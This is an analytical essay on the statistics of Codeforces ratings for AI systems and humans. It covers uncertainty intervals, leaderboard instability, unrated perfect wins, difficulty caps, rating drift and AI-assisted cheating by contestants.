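### Why these intervals are too narrow

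The information formula assumes that every problem is an independent test, but problems from the same contest have much in common. Usually the same people wrote them and the same coordinator checked them. They may lean towards one topic. Their difficulty ratings come from the same entrants on the same day, so an unusually tired or strong field shifts all of them at once. Some are two versions of one task, with easier and harder limits, and a system that misunderstands the task is likely to fail both.

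Suppose that a system's effective rating varies from contest to contest by 200 points for such reasons. Fifty problems amount to about eight contests. The variance of the estimate is then

49² + 200²/8 ≈ 7,400

and the standard error is 86 points, not 49. Adding more problems from the same eight contests would reduce the first term but not the second, so the error could never fall below 71. If the variation between contests were 450 points, the error would be about 166.

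The same mistake would be far more serious with standings insertion. The average Codeforces contest in Ebtekar and Liu's data had about 3,000 entrants. If each of them counted as an independent opponent of equal strength, a single contest would give a system's rating a standard error of about 6 points. But as Ebtekar and Liu point out, results against different opponents in one contest are not independent, unlike results from separate matches. All 3,000 comparisons use the system's one performance that day, with the same problems solved and failed. A large field measures that performance precisely, but more contests are needed to show how typical it was.

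Even contests may not be fully independent. In six of the Nvidia rounds, Codeforces held Division 1 and Division 2 contests at the same time, and such contests normally share several problems, so the 51 rounds are closer to 45 separate occasions.

A practical remedy is to resample whole contests. From a list of 50 contests, a computer draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the rating from that selection. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratings gives the interval. Because each contest is drawn with all its problems, this method accounts for whatever those problems have in common, without any assumption about the size of the effect. It does need a reasonable number of contests, and it can't correct for a ceiling like the one in the lower divisions.

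### Human ratings have errors too

A human's published rating is also an estimate. A quarter of a Codeforces rating comes from the latest contest, so its variance settles at one seventh of the variance of a single result, as the previous section explained. Its standard error is therefore the square root of one seventh, or about 38%, of the per-contest spread. With a spread of 223 points, the standard error is about 84 points and the 95% interval is ±168 points. Even for someone who has entered several hundred contests, the rating is about as precise as the average of seven.

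That calculation assumes the person's skill stays the same. In Ebtekar and Liu's simulation, skill also changes randomly by about 35 points between contests, and the rating follows these changes with a delay. The standard error then rises to about 93 points.

A better formula would not help much. Under the simplest assumptions of Elo-MMR, with a spread of 223 and the same changes in skill, the uncertainty settles at about 85 points. Old results become less informative as the person improves or gets rusty, so a long history does not make up for the noise in recent contests. Averaging someone's last 50 performances would not solve this either, because skill would drift by about 250 points (35 × √50) over that many contests.

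Suppose an AI system's true level is 3,500 and a human's is 3,400, and the developer has run the system on so many past contests that its average is exactly right. The human's published rating will still fall between about 3,230 and 3,570 in 95 cases out of 100, so the apparent gap will range from a lead of about 270 points for the AI system to a lead of about 70 for the human. In roughly one case in eight, the human's rating will be higher even though the AI system is better. The 95% interval for the gap will exclude zero in only about one case in five.

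The next table adds the two errors, each squared, for an AI system with a limited number of contests.

| AI system's contests | 95% interval for the gap, AI spread of 223 | 95% interval for the gap, AI spread of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±220 | ±358 |
| 50 | ±180 | ±220 |
| Unlimited | ±168 | ±168 |

Published ratings alone therefore cannot establish whether an AI system or one person is stronger when their true ratings differ by 100 points, however many contests the system enters. Most of the remaining error is in the human's rating, and testing the AI system more does not reduce it. If the AI spread is 223, going from 50 contests to an unlimited number narrows the interval by only 12 points on each side.

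Comparisons with a large group of humans are more reliable because errors in their ratings partly cancel out. If 100 people's ratings each have an independent error of 84 points, their average has a standard error of about 8. Published ratings can therefore support a claim that a system outperforms most rated competitors. Showing that it outperforms a particular champion requires results from contests both entered, and more of them if the gap is small.

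### Ratings published without intervals

Ratings of AI systems are rarely reported with uncertainty intervals. Zheng and colleagues' main table gives ratings for 20 models without intervals, although their method produces a standard deviation for each estimate. Four of the models are rated 984, 992, 999 and 1,006. Even if each rating had a standard error of only 20 points, which would take about 300 evenly matched problems, the difference between two independent ratings would have a standard error of 28. The order of the four models would then be largely a matter of chance. A paired comparison might separate them, since they attempted the same problems, but the table doesn't include one.

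The two Nvidia papers also give no interval with their contest tables, but they list the place and rating for every round. That is more useful than an interval alone, because a reader can calculate the spread, notice the ceiling in the lower divisions and remove a round that looks wrong. The average of 2,320 alone would not show that the 30-billion model's ratings ranged from 1,882 to 3,830, or that the top rating came from a round in which the same model with access to Python reached only 3,008.

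There is often less evidence for stronger systems. Solvita, the four-agent system of Li and colleagues, has an estimated rating above 3,000 from 12 contests. The paper plots the estimates round by round, without an interval. If the estimate behaved like an average over independent contests, its 95% interval would be about ±130 with a spread of 223 and ±290 with a spread of 500. With the larger spread, a reported 3,000 could mean a true level from 2,710 to 3,290, or from upper Grandmaster to well into Legendary Grandmaster.

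The three versions of Solvita, each built on a different language model, stayed within 80 points of one another after the sixth round. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of the agents doesn't depend on the underlying model. But all three versions worked on the same 12 contests, so a favourable set of problems would have raised all three ratings together. The agreement is some evidence that the versions are equally strong, but not that their ratings are accurate.

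The comparison with the same language models running without the agents is more convincing, because they worked on the same contests and reached only 2,700 to 2,850, at least 150 points lower. Judging how reliable that gap is would require the difference in each of the 12 rounds, as in the comparison of the two smaller Nvidia models. If the differences had a standard deviation of 300 points, as they did for the Nvidia models, the standard error would be about 87 and the 95% interval ±173, so a gap of 150 points could be due to chance.

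## Measuring at the top, where few humans are left

Only about ten people have Codeforces ratings above roughly 3,400, so an AI system's rating in that range depends on how those few people did in recent contests. The table shows three copies of the leaderboard from spring 2026. The middle copy is from 26 April and the right-hand copy is from 26 May. The calculations below use the left-hand copy, here called the main list.

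| Place | Main list | 26 April | 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benq 3,792 | Benq 3,792 | Benq 3,792 |
| 2 | VivaciousAubergine 3,647 | VivaciousAubergine 3,647 | VivaciousAubergine 3,647 |
| 3 | Kevin114514 3,603 | Kevin114514 3,603 | jiangly 3,631 |
| 4 | jiangly 3,583 | jiangly 3,583 | Kevin114514 3,574 |
| 5 | turmax 3,559 | strapple 3,515 | maroonrk 3,521 |
| 6 | tourist 3,541 | tourist 3,470 | strapple 3,515 |
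| 7 | strapple 3,515 | dXqwq 3,436 | Radewoosh 3,461 |
| 8 | ksun48 3,461 | Radewoosh 3,415 | tourist 3,428 |
| 9 | dXqwq 3,436 | Otomachi_Una 3,413 | turmax 3,378 |
| 10 | Otomachi_Una 3,413 | Um_nik 3,376 | Um_nik 3,376 |

The top two places are the same on all three lists, but the rest of the order is unstable. Turmax is fifth on the main list with a rating of 3,559 but is missing from the April list, where 3,376 was enough for tenth place. By late May turmax had 3,378, 181 points lower than on the main list. Movements of this size are unsurprising if a human rating has a standard error of about 84 points, as the previous section estimated.

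### Headcounts and percentiles

A Codeforces user, 123gjweq2, published a histogram of 2024 ratings for 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests, including one in the previous six months. A rating of 3,000 was at the 99.93rd percentile, which leaves about 63 people above it. The same calculation gives the other 2024 figures in the next table. The count for a rating of 3,206 comes from DeepSeek, which equated its V4 model's rating with 23rd place among active humans. The last two rows come from the three leaderboards.

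| Rating | People above it | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | about 5,400 | 2024 |
| 2,400 | about 700 | 2024 |
| 3,000 | about 63 | 2024 |
| 3,206 | 22 | April 2026 |
| 3,400 | 8, 9 or at least 10, depending on the list | spring 2026 |
| 3,700 | 1 | spring 2026 |

These numbers have to come from counting people. The histogram has a mean of 1,205 and a standard deviation of 378, and a bell curve with those values would predict only 0.1 people above 3,000. The real distribution has a much longer upper tail, so a percentile calculated from the mean and standard deviation would make a strong AI system's rating look far rarer than it is.

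The same 63 people give very different percentiles for a rating of 3,000, depending on who else is in the count:

| Group | Size | Percentile of a 3,000 rating |
|---|---|---|
| All registered accounts | over 1,000,000 | above 99.99 |
| Active users with six or more contests | 89,352 | 99.93 |
| Those of them at 1,900 or above (Division 1) | about 5,400 | 98.8 |
| Those of them at 2,400 or above | about 700 | 91 |

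AlphaCode's two percentiles from 2022 (about 46% of a contest's entrants and 72% of recently active users) differ for the same reason. Li and colleagues suspected that stronger competitors enter contests more often. For attendance to explain the whole difference, users rated above AlphaCode would have to enter about three times as often as users rated below it. Out of every 100 users, if the 72 weaker ones entered once each and the 28 stronger ones three times each, they would contribute 72 and 84 entries, so the weaker users would make up 46% of the field.

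Under 123gjweq2's stricter definition of an active user, a rating of 1,238 is at about the 59th percentile, since 55% of that group were below 1,200 and roughly 75% were below 1,400. Some of the drop from 72% may be due to the two years between the counts. OpenAI put o1-preview, rated 1,258, at the 62nd percentile, close to the 61st or so it would get in this group.

Among 89,352 people, tenth place is the 99.99th percentile and first place is the 99.999th, but by Elo's formula the leader of the main list should finish ahead of the tenth-placed competitor 90% of the time. A headcount, such as "eight people are rated higher", is easier to interpret than a percentile, as long as it comes with a date.

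### Google's 3,455

Reports described Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3,455 as better than all but seven humans, which matches the list of 26 May. Six people are above 3,455 on the list of 26 April, and eight are above it on the main list, one of them by only six points. Nine are above it on a September 2024 leaderboard shown beside the user post *2023 Codeforces Rating Distribution*. The system would therefore rank between seventh and tenth depending on the date of the list, even before allowing for error in its rating.

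Google announced the figure without a margin of error, and Google DeepMind's note on methods gives neither a margin nor a formula. The difficulty ratings came from clist.by, an independent site that collects contest results. The user dhuamanilu (2026) noticed that Google had labelled the result "No tools", meaning the model could not run its code before submitting, which makes the figure more impressive.

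Google excluded problems rated 1,500 or lower, so it more likely used the problem-based method. Inserting a system into human standings requires its score on the whole contest. If Google did use the standings, it presumably assumed that the model would have solved the easy problems.

A standard error of 100 points is a reasonable guess under either method. With standings insertion, the error would be 100 after 25 contests if the per-contest spread is 500 points, or after five if it is 223. Codeforces holds about one round a week, so seven months would include around 30 rounds. With the problem-based method, the error depends on how many problems were hard enough to be informative. About twelve problems with difficulty ratings near 3,455 would be enough for an error of 100.

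Easier problems add almost no information about a top system's rating. For a system rated 3,455, one problem rated 3,500 provides as much information as 60 problems rated 2,500, or more than 10,000 rated 1,600. The number of problems rated above 3,000, which Google did not publish, is therefore much more relevant than the total of 222.

With a standard error of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 3,260 to 3,650. At the upper end, only Benq is ahead on the main list, with VivaciousAubergine three points below that end. At the lower end, all ten are ahead, and based on DeepSeek's count of 22 people above 3,206, there could be about twice as many. The result is compatible with any place from second to roughly 23rd.

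Single problems also affect the estimate more than the size of the test suggests. Without a prior, the problem-based method depends only on how many problems were solved, not which ones. At a standard error of 100, one more or one fewer solved problem changes the estimate by 100²/174, or about 58 points. One more would have raised the estimate from 3,455 to about 3,513, with seven people ahead on the main list, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 3,397, behind all ten.

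A careless mistake on an easy problem lowers a system's rating by 58 points, the same as a failure on the hardest one. According to the formula, a system rated 3,455 should fail only one in 245 problems rated 2,500. A model that occasionally misreads a simple problem statement will fail more often than that, so its rating will understate its ability on hard problems.

Repeating the test would reveal some of this variation. Google generally averaged several runs on smaller benchmarks, and it ran its model four times on the mathematics olympiad and eight times on the physics and chemistry olympiads. On Codeforces it made one attempt per problem. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in one run and 1,503 and 1,483 in the others, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. These models were much weaker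 than Deep Think, and eight contests is a small sample, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the contests and human opponents were identical in every run, so the differences came from the models.

The missing formula could matter even more. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later reported 1,530 for the same version. Zheng, Dong and colleagues use this case to argue against comparing ratings from different set-ups.

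If Deep Think's rating of 3,455 is accurate, it has about a 13% chance of finishing ahead of Benq in a contest. At the upper end of the interval, the chance is 31%. The result is strong evidence of elite performance, but it does not support the claim that Deep Think is superhuman in contests.

### Why first place has no rating

A system that beats every human in a contest creates a different problem. The insertion method then has to find a rating at which the humans' chances of finishing ahead add up to zero. Each chance is positive at any finite rating, so no such rating exists. Raising the rating makes the chances smaller, so a higher rating always fits the win slightly better.

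Some evaluations have published ratings for wins because they use a different equation. Zheng, Dong and colleagues took theirs from Quan and colleagues, whose version omits the leading 1. It gives a winner the rating at which one human is expected to finish ahead, which should be the rating for second place.

Another convention would be to assume that half a person is expected to finish ahead, a compromise between first place and second. The next table shows what beating the ten people on the main list would be worth under various conventions, if nobody else took part.

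| Humans expected ahead of the winner | Rating for a win |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,960 |
| 0.5 | about 4,100 |
| 0.1 | about 4,390 |
| 0.01 | about 4,790 |
| 0 | no limit |

Beyond the first few rows, every tenfold reduction adds about 400 points. The contest result gives no reason to prefer one row over another. A commenter on a post by the user galen_colin called first-place performance "somewhat ill-defined" and used second place to describe the strongest entrants' level instead. The commenter put average second-place performance at 3,800 to 3,900, which fits the calculation, since all ten leaders rarely enter the same contest.

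Even with a fixed convention, the rating for a win depends on who competes. Under the convention that one person is expected to finish ahead, beating all ten gives a rating of about 3,960. That would fall to about 3,900 without Benq and about 3,720 with only the bottom five. Adding 50 people rated 3,000 and 650 rated 2,400, roughly the size of a Division 1 field, would raise the rating for a win over the full field to about 4,010. A system that wins every contest it enters would therefore have a higher average in months when the leaders competed.

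Codeforces can still update a human winner's rating because it uses the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, which is always worse than first. Suppose an account rated 3,455 won a contest against the ten. Its expected place was about 7.3, and the geometric mean of 7.3 and 1 is 2.7. An expected place of 2.7 corresponds to a rating of about 3,850, so the account would move halfway there, to about 3,650.

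This rule postpones the difficulty. Once an account is far ahead of everyone, its expected place is barely worse than first, and taking the geometric mean with 1 halves the gap between the two. That gap is the expected number of people ahead of the account. Halving it requires a rating about 120 points higher, and the account's rating rises by half of that. Ignoring Codeforces' small corrections against inflation, an unbeaten account would thus gain about 60 points from every win, without limit. After twenty straight wins, its rating would mainly reflect how many contests it had entered.

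These calculations use only finishing places and leave out the margin of victory, which is also evidence of the winner's strength. OpenAI's system scored almost twice as many points as the best human in the algorithm division of AtCoder's 2026 finals, but a one-point win would have counted the same.

Ratings based on a last-place finish have the same defect. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek's V3.1 model solved one problem in one of Zheng, Dong and colleagues' runs and none in another, and the two ratings differed by 1,348 points.

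### Systems that solve every problem

The problem-based method cannot assign a finite rating to a system that solves every problem, for a similar reason. At any finite rating there is some chance of failing each problem, so the expected number of solved problems is always below the total. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the AtCoder algorithm division, and The Decoder reports that observers considered two of them exceptionally difficult. The method could not give that result a finite rating, however high the problems' difficulty ratings were.

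When a system solves every problem, a prior makes its estimated rating finite but also largely determines it. In the four-problem contest used earlier, with difficulties of 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400, such a system would get about 2,390 with a prior of 1,500 ± 500, and about 2,660 with a prior of 1,500 ± 1,000.

It is more honest to report a perfect score as a lower limit on the system's rating than as a single estimate. One such limit is the rating at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time, since the true rating is unlikely to be below that. The next table gives this limit for a run of solved problems that all have a difficulty rating of 3,500. For comparison, its last column shows the single estimate obtained by counting half a problem as failed.

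| Problems rated 3,500, all solved | Lower limit | Estimate with half a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,534 | 3,882 |
| 10 | 3,683 | 4,011 |
| 20 | 3,817 | 4,136 |
| 50 | 3,984 | 4,298 |

It would take 18 such problems solved without a failure to push the lower limit above Benq's rating of 3,792, if the problems are independent and their difficulty ratings are correct. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the real requirement is higher.

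The table uses 3,500 because it is the top of the Codeforces difficulty scale, which starts at 800. By MikeMirzayanov's definition of a difficulty rating, Benq should solve a problem rated exactly 3,500 about 84% of the time. Even the hardest problems on the official scale would be too easy to accurately measure a system stronger than Benq.

But many problems with the top rating are harder than 3,500. An older proposal on the site, *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, gives a problem the rating of an imaginary contestant whose expected rank equals the number of people who solved it. If only the ten leaders took part, a problem that three of them solved would get about 3,710, and a problem with a single solver would get about 3,960. A problem that nobody solved would have no rating, for the same reason that a winner has none. Between five and six of the ten would be expected to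 solve a problem that this method rates at 3,500. The cap therefore gives the same rating to a problem that five of the world's ten best can solve and one that none of them can.

The commenter under galen_colin's post proposed raising the cap to about 3,700 because competitors had become stronger since Codeforces introduced the cap. The cap pulls AI systems' ratings down because a system gets too little credit for solving a problem whose true difficulty is 3,900, and too large a penalty for failing it.

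Some of the hardest problems have much lower official ratings. galen_colin found that problem 1919H, which nobody solved during its contest, had a difficulty rating of 2,000, and that another unsolved problem, 1909I, had 1,900. galen_colin suggests that one user, rainboy, was responsible. rainboy usually attempts the hardest problems first, so he sometimes solves one that the leaders don't, while his own rating stays below 2,300. When only a handful of people solve a problem, one such solver can lower its difficulty rating. Remosk (2023), in *How did codeforces calculate the difficulty of the problems?*, had already suspected the same of problem 1603F, which had a difficulty rating of 2,700. The only strong programmers to solve it were two Legendary Grandmasters and rainboy.

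Suppose one problem in a test like Google's was listed at 2,000 instead of 3,500. A system rated 3,455 would then be expected to solve it almost every time, instead of 44% of the time. If the system's rating had a standard error of 100, the mistake would lower that rating by about 30 points, whether or not the system solved the problem. Google avoided these particular errors by using difficulty ratings from clist.by. Some users in the thread considered those ratings more accurate, although a reply on behalf of Codeforces said that many of them were odd too.

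### How luck inflates the leader's rating

The person at the top of a leaderboard is usually both very good and recently lucky. Suppose ten people have exactly the same skill, 3,500, and each published rating contains an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 84 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, or about 130 points. The leader would typically be rated about 3,630 and the person in last place about 3,370, and luck alone would determine the order.

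On the main list, first and tenth place are 379 points apart, compared with 260 in this example. Chance alone could therefore produce about two thirds of the observed gap, though the ten are probably not equally skilled.

If real differences in skill are larger, luck explains less of the leader's position. Another estimate uses how quickly the number of people falls as ratings rise. There are more people just below any high rating than just above it, so someone rated 3,500 is more often a slightly weaker player on a good run than a stronger one on a bad run. About 63 people were above 3,000 and ten are at or above 3,413. If the numbers keep falling at that rate and the error is 84 points, a high rating overstates skill by about 30 points on average. The current leader's rating plausibly overstates their skill by 30 to 130 points, depending on how close together the best players really are.

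People also choose when to compete, and their ratings do not change between contests. Benq has 3,792 and strapple has 3,515 on all three lists, so both probably entered no rated contest in the weeks between them. Someone who takes a break after a lucky contest keeps the inflated rating, which would usually fall within a few rounds if they kept competing.

This matters for AI systems whose developers average over many past contests, because such an average does not have the same upward bias. Suppose an AI system's true level is 3,500, the same as the ten equal players. If it were measured precisely, its rating would be 3,500 and the leader's would be 3,630, so Elo's formula would give it a 32% chance of finishing ahead of the leader, when the true chance is 50%.

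The bias can also change how we interpret Google's figure. Deep Think's 3,455 is 337 points below Benq's rating. With standard errors of 100 and 84 points, the 95% interval for that gap is about ±256, so the system appears to be clearly behind. Subtracting 130 points for the leader's luck leaves a gap of 207, which is within the margin of error, but subtracting 30 leaves 307, which is outside it. Whether Deep Think's rating is distinguishable from the best active human's level therefore depends on the size of the bias, which nobody has measured.

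Record peaks are a worse benchmark, because they select the luckiest moment as well as the luckiest person. The September 2024 leaderboard gives Korotkevich a peak of 4,009, compared with 3,541 on the main list, though the strength behind a given rating may also have changed in between. If a competitor's skill stayed constant over 100 contests, their peak rating would be 130 to 210 points above their true level on average. Ratings a few contests apart share many of the same results, but those eight or more contests apart are nearly independent, so 100 contests contain at least a dozen separate chances for a lucky high. A peak of 4,009 would then fit a skill of about 3,800 to 3,880, and an AI system that averaged 3,850 would be roughly that competitor's equal despite appearing 159 points behind.

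The same selection inflates AI ratings when a developer tests several versions and publishes the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has an independent standard error of 100, the highest will exceed the true level by about 154 points on average. Rerunning the chosen version on new contests would remove this bias, because luck in the earlier contests would not carry over.

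## Rating drift on Codeforces

Korotkevich's 4,009 in August 2024 and Benq's 3,792 in spring 2026 are both Codeforces ratings, but the same rating may not have represented the same level of skill on the two dates. Elo's formula depends only on differences between ratings, so it does not tie a rating of 3,800 to a fixed level of skill. Rating drift is a change over time in the skill that a given rating represents. With inflation, a rating comes to represent less skill, and with deflation, more.

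If every Codeforces competitor improved by the same amount, their expected places would stay the same and no rating would change, although holding a 2,000 would take more skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, using rating gains as a measure of growing skill. Some users' practice records suggested help from AI, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users who had not reached the two big proctored competitions for students, each standard deviation of this pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. Yao could detect this because the users differed from one another. If AI had slowed everyone's learning equally, the slowdown would not appear in the ratings.

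### How points enter and leave the pool

The Codeforces update has a slight upward bias because it sets a person's target place to the geometric mean of their expected and actual places. For example, a competitor whose expected place is fifth might finish first in half of all contests and ninth in the other half. Their average place is fifth, as expected, but their target places are 2.2 and 6.7, which average about 4.5, so their rating gradually rises.

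The formulas Mirzayanov published in 2015 contain two deductions to counter such effects. The first shifts all the rating changes in a contest by the same amount, so that they add up to slightly less than zero. The second applies when the highest-rated entrants, about 150 people in a round of 1,400, would gain points on average. Everyone in the round then loses that average, up to ten points. Ebtekar and Liu describe the site's rules as ad hoc heuristics that also hold back "rampant inflation".

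This kind of deduction lowers the rating of everyone except people who skipped the round. It doesn't change anyone's expected place in the next contest, so later results don't restore the points.

New accounts can raise other people's ratings. A newcomer who starts at 1,500 but performs at a 1,100 level loses 400 points over the first contests, and other players gain them. If the newcomer then quits, those points stay in the other players' ratings. Strong players who leave have the opposite effect. Someone who climbs from 1,500 to 2,500 and retires removes 1,000 points that others lost along the way. The overall level of ratings depends on the balance of these flows, which can change from year to year.

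People who enter out of competition, such as Division 1 members in a Division 2 round, appear in the standings but not in the rating calculation, so they neither give nor take points. When Codeforces disqualifies a cheater and recalculates the round, the other participants get back the points that the account took. If it catches the account only months later and does not recalculate, they do not get those points back.

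### Starting ratings

New accounts started with a rating of 1,500 until May 2020, when Codeforces lowered the figure to 1,400. MikeMirzayanov gave three reasons: newcomers would add fewer points to the overall rating, they would no longer watch their rating fall from 1,500 towards its true value while they were still learning, and users rated below 1,500 would have less reason to abandon an account and open a new one.

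The same change hid the starting value. A new account shows a rating of 0, but the calculation treats it as 1,400. The site adds the difference to the displayed rating over the first six rounds, in steps of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50. A newcomer who gains 200 points in the first round therefore has 1,600 in the calculation and 700 on the profile page. After three rounds, the displayed rating is still 300 points too low. Interpreting a new account's rating, whether human or AI, therefore requires knowing how many rounds it has entered. AtCoder also shows newcomers a reduced rating, and its gap closes more slowly. One commenter under the announcement was still about 100 points short there after 13 contests.

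Lowering the starting value should cause deflation. Each new account now adds 100 fewer points, and a Codeforces user suggested that all ratings would settle about 100 points lower once enough people had joined and left.

On TopCoder, newcomers kept getting better. A constant starting rating would cause deflation, because these newcomers would get the same rating as weaker ones from earlier years. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) points out that contests become harder as existing players improve, and that newcomers can practise on recent rounds or arrive with experience from other sites. It proposes a starting rating of 1,200 that rises by a fixed amount every year. With an increase of 20 points a year, for example, someone who joined ten years after the first contest would start at 1,400.

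### The forum evidence

Codeforces users have argued about rating drift for more than a decade, mostly from small samples. In 2015, a user trying to reconstruct the rating formula from contest data found that the mean rating of Division 1 entrants was rising. The user took this as evidence of inflation, but warned that the data were slightly old and that the problem had probably eased since. In *Is rating inflation real?*, meme (2019) also suspected inflation, because newer users seemed to reach the same titles faster, but called the observation purely anecdotal.

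The first count of points came from BOOBA (2020), in *Codeforces rating deflation?*, who added up everybody's rating changes in five contests:

| Contest | Entrants | Mean rating | Total change | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 626, Division 1 | 788 | 2,195 | −5,689 | −7.2 |
| Round 631, Division 1 | 1,273 | 2,175 | −1,058 | −0.8 |
| Round 633, Division 1 | 1,392 | 2,161 | −14,764 | −10.6 |
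| Round 635, Division 1 | 1,406 | 2,170 | −11,777 | −8.4 |
| Round 635, Division 2 | 14,830 | 1,377 | −155,190 | −10.5 |

Mirzayanov's two deductions explain the size of these losses. Together they remove between about one and eleven points per person, and all five averages fall in that range. The two losses above ten points are close to the maximum. In those rounds, the highest-rated entrants would have gained about ten points or more on average without the larger deduction. If they would have gained more than ten, their ratings still rose on average. Top ratings can therefore rise in a contest that removes thousands of points from the entrants as a whole.

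The 155,190-point loss is weaker evidence of deflation than it looks, because the total includes newcomers, who then started at 1,500. A newcomer who performed at 1,100 would have lost about 100 points in that round, so about 1,550 such people, a tenth of the field, would account for the entire loss and leave everyone else with no change on average. The Division 1 losses can't come from newcomers, because new accounts don't qualify for that division. But those losses cover only four rounds held over a few weeks, as a reply under BOOBA's post objected. The same reply argued that ratings were inflating, since the top users had higher ratings than a couple of years earlier.

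The mean rating of Division 1 entrants, which both the 2015 analysis and BOOBA used, is a poor measure of drift. In the 2024 histogram, the number of people falls by a factor of about 1.5 for every 100 points above 1,900. In a distribution of this shape, the mean of everyone above a cutoff is a fixed distance above it, here about 250 points, which gives 2,150 for a cutoff of 1,900. If every rating rose by 100 points, about 50% more people would qualify for Division 1, but the mean would hardly change because the newcomers would be rated between 1,900 and 2,000. BOOBA's means of 2,161 to 2,195 are close to the predicted 2,150 and would have been much the same after a large drift.

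In *Rating deflation in 2020 Div. 2*, Jarekczek (2022) describes returning to Codeforces after four years and dropping from 1,741 to 1,597. Jarekczek also noticed that a veteran of 777 rounds had lost about 150 points sometime in 2020. The easiest problem of a Division 2 round had 6,141 solvers in February 2019 and 13,356 in February 2021, but harder problems had no such growth. Codeforces had evidently attracted many weak newcomers during the pandemic.

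According to a count in Jarekczek's thread, the total number of users grew by 40% while the number rated below 1,200 grew almost fivefold. Part of the second increase probably comes from the new display rule, under which most newcomers appear below 1,200 for their first few rounds whatever their skill. Another user observed that placing 1,100th in a field of about 12,800 gave a performance rating above 1,900 in 2020 but only about 1,700 two years later. That fits deflation, since the same people might have lower ratings, but it fits a weaker field equally well. One reply pointed out that a single user's graph and two chosen problems could support almost any conclusion.

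None of these analyses follows a large group of people whose skill is known to have stayed constant, so they can't distinguish a change in the rating scale from a change in skill. At most, they make it likely that points have flowed in both directions and that the balance changed around 2020.

### The top rating since 2024

Korotkevich (tourist) became the first person to reach 4,000 on 30 August 2024. MikeMirzayanov (2024), in *Congratulations*, described this as a first in the history of competitive programming. (Replies under a post by YTAaronQwQ, which celebrated his passing 3,900, mention that the site had already shown him at 4,000 in 2016, because of a mistake in the formula.) Jiang (jiangly) was the second. The table gives copies of the leaderboard since then, two of them from the pages of the user posts *Why did Codeforces change the initial rating from 1500 to 0?* and *Tourist Day!*

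| Date of copy | Leader | Second place | Tenth place | Mean of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | tourist 4,009 | 3,773 | 3,447 | 3,649 |
| 9 January 2025 | jiangly 3,977 | 3,815 | 3,358 | 3,572 |
| 22 February 2025 | tourist 3,856 | 3,747 | 3,431 | 3,587 |
| 26 April 2026 | Benq 3,792 | 3,647 | 3,376 | 3,525 |
| 26 May 2026 | Benq 3,792 | 3,647 | 3,376 | 3,532 |

The leader's rating fell by 217 points between the first and last copies of the list, and the mean of the top ten fell by about 117. Luck in individual ratings would give the difference between two such means a standard error of about 38 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in the mean. Deflation would produce it, but so would a weaker group of leaders. Only four people are on both lists, and Korotkevich's fall from 4,009 to 3,428 accounts for half of the fall in the mean.

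These movements matter for anyone who defines "superhuman" by a fixed number. The Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* set its threshold at 3,985, the top human rating on 31 December 2024. The answer would be yes if an AI lab announced and verified a higher rating by the end of 2025. None of the AI ratings listed earlier comes within 500 points of that threshold.

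A future system with an exact rating of 3,850 would have failed a "beat the best human" test by 135 points in December 2024 and by six points in late February 2025, but passed it by 58 points in April 2026. Elo's formula gives the system a 31% chance of finishing ahead of the December 2024 leader and a 58% chance of finishing ahead of the April 2026 leader. Only the person at the top, and possibly the rating scale, changed between these tests.

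If the decline from 3,985 to 3,792 came entirely from deflation, a rating of 3,850 would represent more skill in 2026 than in 2024, so it could not be right for the system in both years. If the scale stayed the same and the leaders became weaker or less lucky, the system would be better than the best human of 2026 but not the best of 2024. A rating should therefore be reported with the dates of the contests behind it and compared with human ratings earned around the same time.

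### AI-assisted cheating

Since September 2024, Codeforces has restricted the use of AI in its rounds. Contestants may not give a model any part of the problem statement to get a solution, or ask it to repair a rejected program. They may use AI to translate the statement and to complete routine code. Mike Mirzayanov wrote that the site would keep detecting cheating as before, by looking for matching programs whose shared code was not public before the round. Commenters replied that a model can write a different program for every user. Mirzayanov answered that the site also can't tell whether a contestant is working alone or with a large team, and that it can't enforce every rule strictly online.

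AtCoder went further, first by generally prohibiting generative AI in its beginner and regular contests but not in its hardest series, for which the organisers planned problems that AI could not solve (AtCoder, 2024). In October 2025, it extended the ban to that series, with translation using a prescribed prompt as the only exception (AtCoder, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, 2025).

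User reports suggest that cheating became common on Codeforces in 2025. soullless (2025), in *Mass cheating using AI*, estimated after a round in March that the number of cheaters had grown at least tenfold. In June, YF_YUSUF (2025), in *Codeforces need a new anti-cheat system*, counted at least ten accounts rated below 1,200 among the top 20 official finishers. According to chenhongrui (2025), in *A Concern Regarding AI*, seven of the top ten in a Division 2 round that December had used AI. By April 2026, DNR no longer believed that Division 1 was free of cheaters. These users were complaining about particular rounds that alarmed them, so we can infer little from their reports about typical rounds. A low rating is also weak proof of cheating, since a strong newcomer's displayed rating starts near zero.

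Cheating with models should lower honest players' ratings. Suppose a cheater opens an account, which enters the calculation at 1,400, and performs at 2,600 with a model's help. The account gains about 300 points, and the other entrants lose them because the changes in a round add up to roughly zero. One user counted 124 disqualified accounts among the top 3,000 finishers of a round, or about 4%. If the site had missed all of them and each had gained 300 points, the rest of a field of 15,000 would have lost a total of 37,200 points, or about 2.5 each. Over thirty such rounds, a regular competitor would lose about 75 points if the cheaters kept using new accounts. An account that has already reached 2,600 takes much less from the others, because they are no longer expected to beat it.

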